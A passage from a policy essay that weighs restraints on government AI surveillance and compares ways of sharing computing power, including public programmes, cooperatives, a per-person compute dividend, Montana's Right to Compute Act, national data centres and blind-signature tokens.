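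| Court ruling | Months or years | A higher court or a new law | The constitution and existing law | People who don't know they are being watched cannot sue |
| Legislation | Years | Repeal, exemptions or a new interpretation | Voters, through their representatives | Legislators may not know what they need to prohibit |

The quickest restraints on surveillance have the least democratic authority and are the easiest to evade. Legislation has the most authority, but a new use of AI can become routine before a legislature has debated it. A supplier's refusal is therefore most valuable when it gives legislators time to act. The department spent seven months replacing Claude, but Congress did not settle the question in that time, so the delay was of little use.

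The restraints have worked better together. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor who objected to the NSA's programmes, revealed that the agency was collecting records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk, which it had done for more than eleven years. In May 2015 an appeals court ruled that the law did not authorise the collection. The law was due to expire a few weeks later, and in June Congress replaced it with one that ended the bulk collection. The NSA later gave up the narrower system that followed, which had produced little useful intelligence. But this process started only because an individual broke the law, and fewer people will have the chance to expose a system that needs fewer contractors.

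### Testing a restraint from inside

Evidence that a restraint works has to show that the surveillance itself decreased. After a supplier refuses to do an analysis for an agency, for example, an inspector with a security clearance could check whether the agency obtained it from another supplier, an open-weight model or a contractor. After a legislature prohibits one source of data, the inspector could count searches of all the others. If searches under Section 702 fell by 50,000 while searches of purchased location data rose by the same amount, the government would have switched sources without searching less.

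Inspectors could also test the staff and the models. At random times, they would submit requests that the law clearly forbids, such as a search for everyone who attended a peaceful protest, without telling staff which requests were tests. They would record how many requests a model refused, how many an official stopped, and how many someone reported. They would also have to include lawful but unusual requests, because a system that refused those would confirm the department's fears.

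The inspectors should report to the legislature and publish the totals every year, even if the details stay secret. If agencies caught nearly all the forbidden requests, and kept doing so under a new president and with a different supplier, citizens would have good reason to trust the restraint. If an agency refused to allow the test, citizens would have to rely on its good character.

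## Which ways of sharing computing power give people independence

People who cannot rely on suppliers, courts or legislators to restrain those who surveil them may want computing power that those watchers do not control. How much independence this gives them depends on who can read their work, who can cut off their access, who sets the terms of use, and how much computing power they get.

A desktop of her own does well on the first three, but it gives her only as much computing as she can afford. The largest open-weight models, such as Kimi K3, do not fit on it, and many people cannot afford even a gaming chip. To use the best models, people have to share a machine that somebody has to run.

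### Guaranteed places on commercial clouds

A government can give people access to large computers quickly by paying companies that already own them. By late 2025 the IndiaAI Mission, a national programme, offered more than 38,000 chips at about 65 rupees (roughly 75 US cents) per chip per hour. Private companies own the chips and the government subsidises the price. Start-ups, researchers, students and public bodies apply for access through a government website.

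This supplies a lot of computing power, but it adds a second party that can take it away. The cloud company can end the service, and the government can decide that a user no longer qualifies. The company can also read the user's work unless confidential computing prevents it.

The European Union's Data Act makes customers less dependent on any one cloud company. Since September 2025, they have been able to leave with at most two months' notice and take their data with them, and from January 2027 companies may not charge them for switching. This helps customers who dislike a change in a company's terms, but not those whom every company refuses to serve.

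### Public computing programmes

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024. The National Science Foundation runs it with other federal agencies and with companies that donate computing, so it is partly a cloud voucher scheme. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated that the pilot's initial computing power equalled about 5,000 H100s, a thousandth of what Google now holds. A federal task force had recommended spending $2.6 billion on the full resource over six years.

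Researchers and teachers at American institutions, and some small companies with federal grants, can apply for computing power through the National AI Research Resource pilot. They describe their projects, and reviewers decide which ones receive it. A scholar who wants to study police surveillance therefore has to explain her plans to a government agency, the National Science Foundation. There is a real risk that it will reject her project because of the topic, since in spring 2025 it cancelled more than a thousand research grants, many of them on diversity or misinformation.

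The European Union had chosen 19 sites for its "AI factories" by October 2025. These are public supercomputers with staff who help companies and researchers use them. Under rules published that year, start-ups and small companies can get up to 5,000 free chip-hours within days for a first experiment, and up to 50,000 free chip-hours through a fast procedure. Larger requests get a fuller review. If every chip were an H100, 50,000 hours would provide about 7 × 10²² operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold in the AI Act. That is enough for a small company to adapt an existing model, but not to build a leading one. The European Commission also wants up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each.

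California's CalCompute is at an earlier stage. Under SB 53, the state's 2025 law on advanced AI, a 14-member consortium is to plan a public computing cluster and report by 1 January 2027, but only if the legislature provides the money. The consortium is to include academics, technical experts, and representatives of workers and of groups such as consumer advocates. People whom AI might affect would therefore help write the rules, which few computing programmes allow.

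These programmes mostly serve researchers and companies. They may make a university less dependent on Google, but a nurse with a private question about her hospital would not qualify for any of them.

### Computers that members own together

A cooperative would let the nurse and her colleagues set their own terms. Suppose a server with eight H100s costs $300,000. A union of 3,000 nurses could buy one for $100 each, but would also have to pay for electricity and someone to run it. Each member would get just under four minutes of one chip a day. The server's 640 gigabytes of memory would be enough for a good open-weight model, but not for Kimi K3. The hospital could not read the members' questions or close their accounts, but the union's administrator might be able to do both.

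Computing cooperatives already exist for institutions. Dutch universities, teaching hospitals and research institutes jointly own SURF, which runs the country's national supercomputer. The members have only partial control, because the government's research council awards the larger allocations of computing time.

Members also have to take part. In 2016, the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, which supports cooperatives, found that in more than 70% of America's rural electricity cooperatives, fewer than a tenth of the members voted in board elections. When members are inattentive, the managers are left in charge, much as in a company, although the members can still remove them if something goes badly wrong.

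### Five and a half minutes a day

In 2024, Sam Altman wondered whether everyone might get "universal basic compute", a share of the computing power behind some future model, instead of a universal basic income. People could use their share, sell it, or donate it to a cause such as cancer research.

Epoch AI put the world's AI computing power at about 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026. Divided equally among 8.2 billion people, that is one H100-equivalent for every 410 people, or about three and a half minutes of H100 time per person per day. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. Six months of growth at that rate would bring the total to about 32 million by November 2026, and each person's share to about 5.6 minutes a day.

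That figure is rough, because most estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* have a range spanning about a factor of two, so about four to eight minutes is plausible. The count also does not subtract chips that have worn out. The shares should grow. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, expect about 200 million AI chips by the end of 2028. If those were all equivalent to H100s, each person would have about 35 minutes a day.

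At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 5.6 minutes provides about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ operations, enough in theory for a model with 100 billion parameters to process 67 answers of 10,000 tokens each. Chips are much less efficient at generating text than at processing input, so six or seven long answers a day may be more realistic, which would still be useful to someone who has no assistant.

The nurse's daily share of computing power would be small. The gaming chip in her desktop does about 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so it could match the share in 22 minutes. The share would be more useful to her than that suggests, because she could use it to run a model too large for her desktop. But it would be worth little money. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, 5.6 minutes a day comes to about $100 a year. Rental prices also change quickly. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges 'Bubble'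 Narrative* (2026) reports that the cost of Nvidia computing time had risen by about 48% in the months before April.

All these figures are for a case where companies give up every chip they have. If a government took only a tenth of the computing power for the dividend, each person would get 34 seconds a day.

### Who runs the pool

A person can do little with a few minutes of one chip. A large model has to stay loaded across many chips while people take turns using it, so the shares would be pooled from the start. The people who run the pool would choose the models, decide which requests the models refuse, and keep or delete the logs. If the pool belonged to OpenAI, a person's share would resemble an ordinary ChatGPT account with a guaranteed allowance.

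People could achieve much more by combining their shares. About 10,000 people could train a model the size of Covenant-72B in a year. About two million, roughly the population of Slovenia, could reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. They would have to agree on what to train, who could use it, and whether to publish it. If a majority voted to publish the model, those who voted against publication would have helped train a model they considered dangerous.

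Sharing the pool equally would also require a register of everybody, to stop people from claiming twice. Altman co-founded a project, now called World, that scans people's irises to prove that each account belongs to a different person. In 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered World to delete the biometric data it had collected in the country. A dividend meant to free people from a few powerful companies could therefore require building a very intrusive database first.

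If people can sell their shares of computing power, ownership may become concentrated. In 1992 Russia gave its citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people needed money and sold their vouchers cheaply, and ownership soon became concentrated. A ban on sales would keep computing power spread out, but it would also prevent poor families from selling spare computing power to buy food. A computing dividend that people can sell may therefore appeal more to those who want to reduce poverty than to those who want to spread power.

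### What a right to compute protects

Another approach limits what governments may do to the owners of computing power, without changing who owns it. Montana became the first US state to enact a "right to compute" in April 2025, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025). The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) allows state and local governments to restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computing only where this is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest".

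This resembles strict scrutiny, the toughest test that American courts apply to laws. A city has to show that its purpose is of the highest order and that no less restrictive measure would achieve it. The Act lists some purposes that qualify, including action against fraud, people who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes, and nuisances from data centres.

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), through which conservative legislators and businesses write model bills, has published a version with much the same test. Legislators in other states have proposed similar measures. New Hampshire's House rejected a constitutional amendment on 7 January 2026 (Bill Sponsor, *New Hampshire General Court Constitutional Amendment 6*, 2026). In March, the Mackinac Center (2026), a free-market institute that supports these laws, reported that a separate New Hampshire bill had had one hearing,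 an Ohio bill had had four, and a South Carolina bill was in committee.

The Mackinac Center also says Montana's law has a shutdown mechanism for AI and a limit to interests in "public health or safety". Earlier versions of the bill contained such provisions, but the final Act has neither. The Act requires only a risk management policy when AI that makes important decisions controls critical infrastructure, and the operator may write the policy after switching the system on.

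The Act protects both individuals and data-centre owners, but probably helps the owners more. It refers to citizens' fundamental rights, but it defines a restriction as one on use by a computer's "owner or invitees", and doesn't say these must be individuals. The James Madison Institute, which supports the law, reads it as covering organisations too. Companies often need local government permits to build data centres, so they have many chances to invoke the Act, while the nurse rarely needs permission to use her desktop. New Hampshire's failed amendment was closer to a personal right, because it protected "the right of individuals".

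If a private company refuses her service, such as when a chatbot's provider closes her account, she has no claim under the Act because no government has restricted her. The Act also doesn't stop anyone from reading what she writes. Montana's legislature helped her more that year with another law, SB 282, which generally requires the police to get a court's approval before obtaining personal electronic data, even if a broker is willing to sell it.

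The Act leaves federal law alone, so the Bureau of Industry and Security can still enforce its customer-identification rule on rented computing in Montana. A state identification rule would be open to challenge, because the Act covers any "condition" or "permit" that restricts use. Montana could probably defend a rule that applied only to customers renting 10,000 chips, if it could show a serious danger that milder measures would not prevent. A rule that made the nurse show her passport to rent one chip for an evening would be much harder to defend. The test favours the high thresholds that supporters of monitoring promise. But the Act is an ordinary statute, so a later legislature could repeal it after an attack.

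### Whose chips and whose companies

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) separates three kinds of dependence a country can have in computing, based on where the chips are, which country's company runs them, and which country's company designed them. The researchers surveyed the AI chips that the major cloud companies rent out and found them in only about 30 countries. According to figures published from their data, American companies ran 87 of the computing hubs, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. Nvidia had designed most of the chips.

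An earlier census by the same researchers divided the world into three groups. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes them as a "Compute North" with enough computing power to develop AI, a "Compute South" equipped mainly to run it, and a "Compute Desert" with no significant computing power. A government in the Compute South could regulate how people on its territory use AI, but it would have few large training runs to inspect. These censuses count public clouds, so they miss machines that a government or company keeps for itself.

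A country's courts and inspectors can reach a data centre on its own soil, but a foreign owner may still answer to another government. In June 2025 an executive of Microsoft France told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without France's agreement. A foreign owner can also withdraw its services. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services, including email, to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, because of sanctions imposed by the European Union but not by India. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

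Owning the data centre solves that problem, but the owner still depends on whoever supplies the chips. Germany's JUPITER supercomputer, which Europe's public computing programme owns, runs on about 24,000 Nvidia chips. The American government can't easily switch it off, but it could refuse to let Europe buy replacement chips, so the machine gives Europe independence for several years at a time.

China has gone furthest towards ending all three kinds of dependence, but it has less computing power as a result. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own Ascend chips, has 7% of the capacity of the largest American one. Most countries could not do even this, because they lack a chip industry and may also lack the electricity. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) treats sovereignty as a range from full domestic control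 to "managed interdependence" with foreign suppliers. A small country might do better with contracts in several countries than with one expensive data centre with ageing chips.

*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) defines the goal as operational control, a country's ability to observe its systems, make decisions about them and act on those decisions. This is a sensible test of independence from foreigners, but it leaves out who within the country has control.

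### Independent countries and dependent citizens

In July 2025, Kazakhstan launched a national supercomputer, Alem.cloud, which the government said would serve universities, start-ups and companies. Because the machine is in Kazakhstan and belongs to the state, foreign cloud companies cannot cut its users off. It performs two quintillion operations a second, equivalent to at least 500 H100s. Using the small model in the earlier estimate to read 10,000 tokens a day for each of Kazakhstan's 20 million people would take about 120 H100s. The government, which has repeatedly intercepted its citizens' internet traffic, therefore owns more than enough computing power to do this, whether or not it ever does.

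National ownership also removes some people who might refuse to help with surveillance. A foreign cloud company may decline to run software that identifies protesters, if only to avoid a scandal at home. A state with its own chips and an open-weight model doesn't need anyone abroad to agree, and its own engineers may find it dangerous to object. Foreign companies have often cooperated with repressive governments, so this protection was never dependable. Still, a dissident in such a country might reasonably prefer a foreign chatbot to a national one, because a foreign government that could read her questions would be less able to arrest her.

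In Pettit's terms, national ownership of computing power frees a country from a foreign master but may leave its citizens with a domestic one. It increases their freedom only if they can control the government that owns the machines. It may well do so in a country with independent courts and a free press, because citizens there can at least vote out their own minister, while they have no vote on the US Secretary of Commerce.

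### How design can change the answers

| Arrangement | Who can read the work | Who can cut it off | Who sets the terms | How much computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own desktop | The owner | Nobody from a distance | The owner | One or a few chips |
| Guaranteed cloud access | Cloud company | Cloud company or government | Cloud company and government | As much as the subsidy covers |
| Public programme | The centre that hosts it | Funding agency | Agency and its reviewers | Thousands of chip-hours per approved project |
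| National data centre | Government | Government, and chip suppliers over time | Government | Hundreds to tens of thousands of chips in all |
| Cooperative | Its administrators | Its board | Its members | What the members can afford |
| Equal dividend | Whoever runs the pool | Whoever runs the pool | Whoever runs the pool | About 5.6 minutes of one chip a day |

These answers assume no special precautions. Confidential computing would improve the answers in the column on reading for every shared machine, although someone with physical access might defeat it. A public pool could divide physical access by having universities or cities host the machines, with no single ministry in charge of them all.

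A pool can also hand out shares without learning who uses them. In 1982 the cryptographer David Chaum proposed a method that he called a blind signature. The nurse's phone picks a random serial number m for a computing token and a second random number r to disguise it. An office that checks her identity has a public key (e, n) and a secret key d. Her phone sends it

m × rᵉ (mod n)

The office confirms that she has not yet had this month's share and signs the disguised number by raising it to the power d. The keys are chosen so that this turns rᵉ back into r, and the phone receives mᵈ × r. It divides by r and keeps mᵈ, a valid signature on a serial number that the office has never seen. When she spends the token, the pool checks the signature and records m so that nobody can use it again. The office has a record that she received a token and the pool has a record that somebody spent one, but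 even together they cannot use the signature to match the two.

Her neighbour would get the same anonymity. The pool could limit the risk of misuse by letting people use only small amounts of computing power anonymously and identifying anyone who wanted to combine thousands of shares. It could also run a filter inside the protected hardware to block help with pathogens. A few long answers a day might still be enough for some attackers, so the pool's models would need the same caution as any other powerful hosted model.

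Users would be harder to cut off if they held their allocations of computing power for a fixed term, could appeal to an independent body, and could move their work to another host. Moving works best with open-weight models, because a user who loses her allocation can run the same model elsewhere. The right to move gives little protection if every host follows the same government's orders, so some hosts should be in another country or belong to their users.

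The pool's charter could give users a share of control over the terms by requiring that a board elected by users approve any change to what the pool records or refuses. It could also bar police and intelligence agencies from accessing the machines and let an outside auditor check that they don't. CalCompute's plan to include workers, consumer advocates and experts is a start, but they would only advise on the framework and couldn't stop a later change to it.

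The amount of computing power a programme can offer depends on its funding, and a single large purchase soon becomes a smaller share of the world's total. If the world's computing power keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, a programme that buys 5,000 chips and then stops will have about one-eighteenth of its original share after three years. A legislature could prevent this by reserving a fixed percentage of new capacity for the public every year, for example as a condition of permits for large data centres. In Montana, a company could challenge that condition under the Right to Compute Act.
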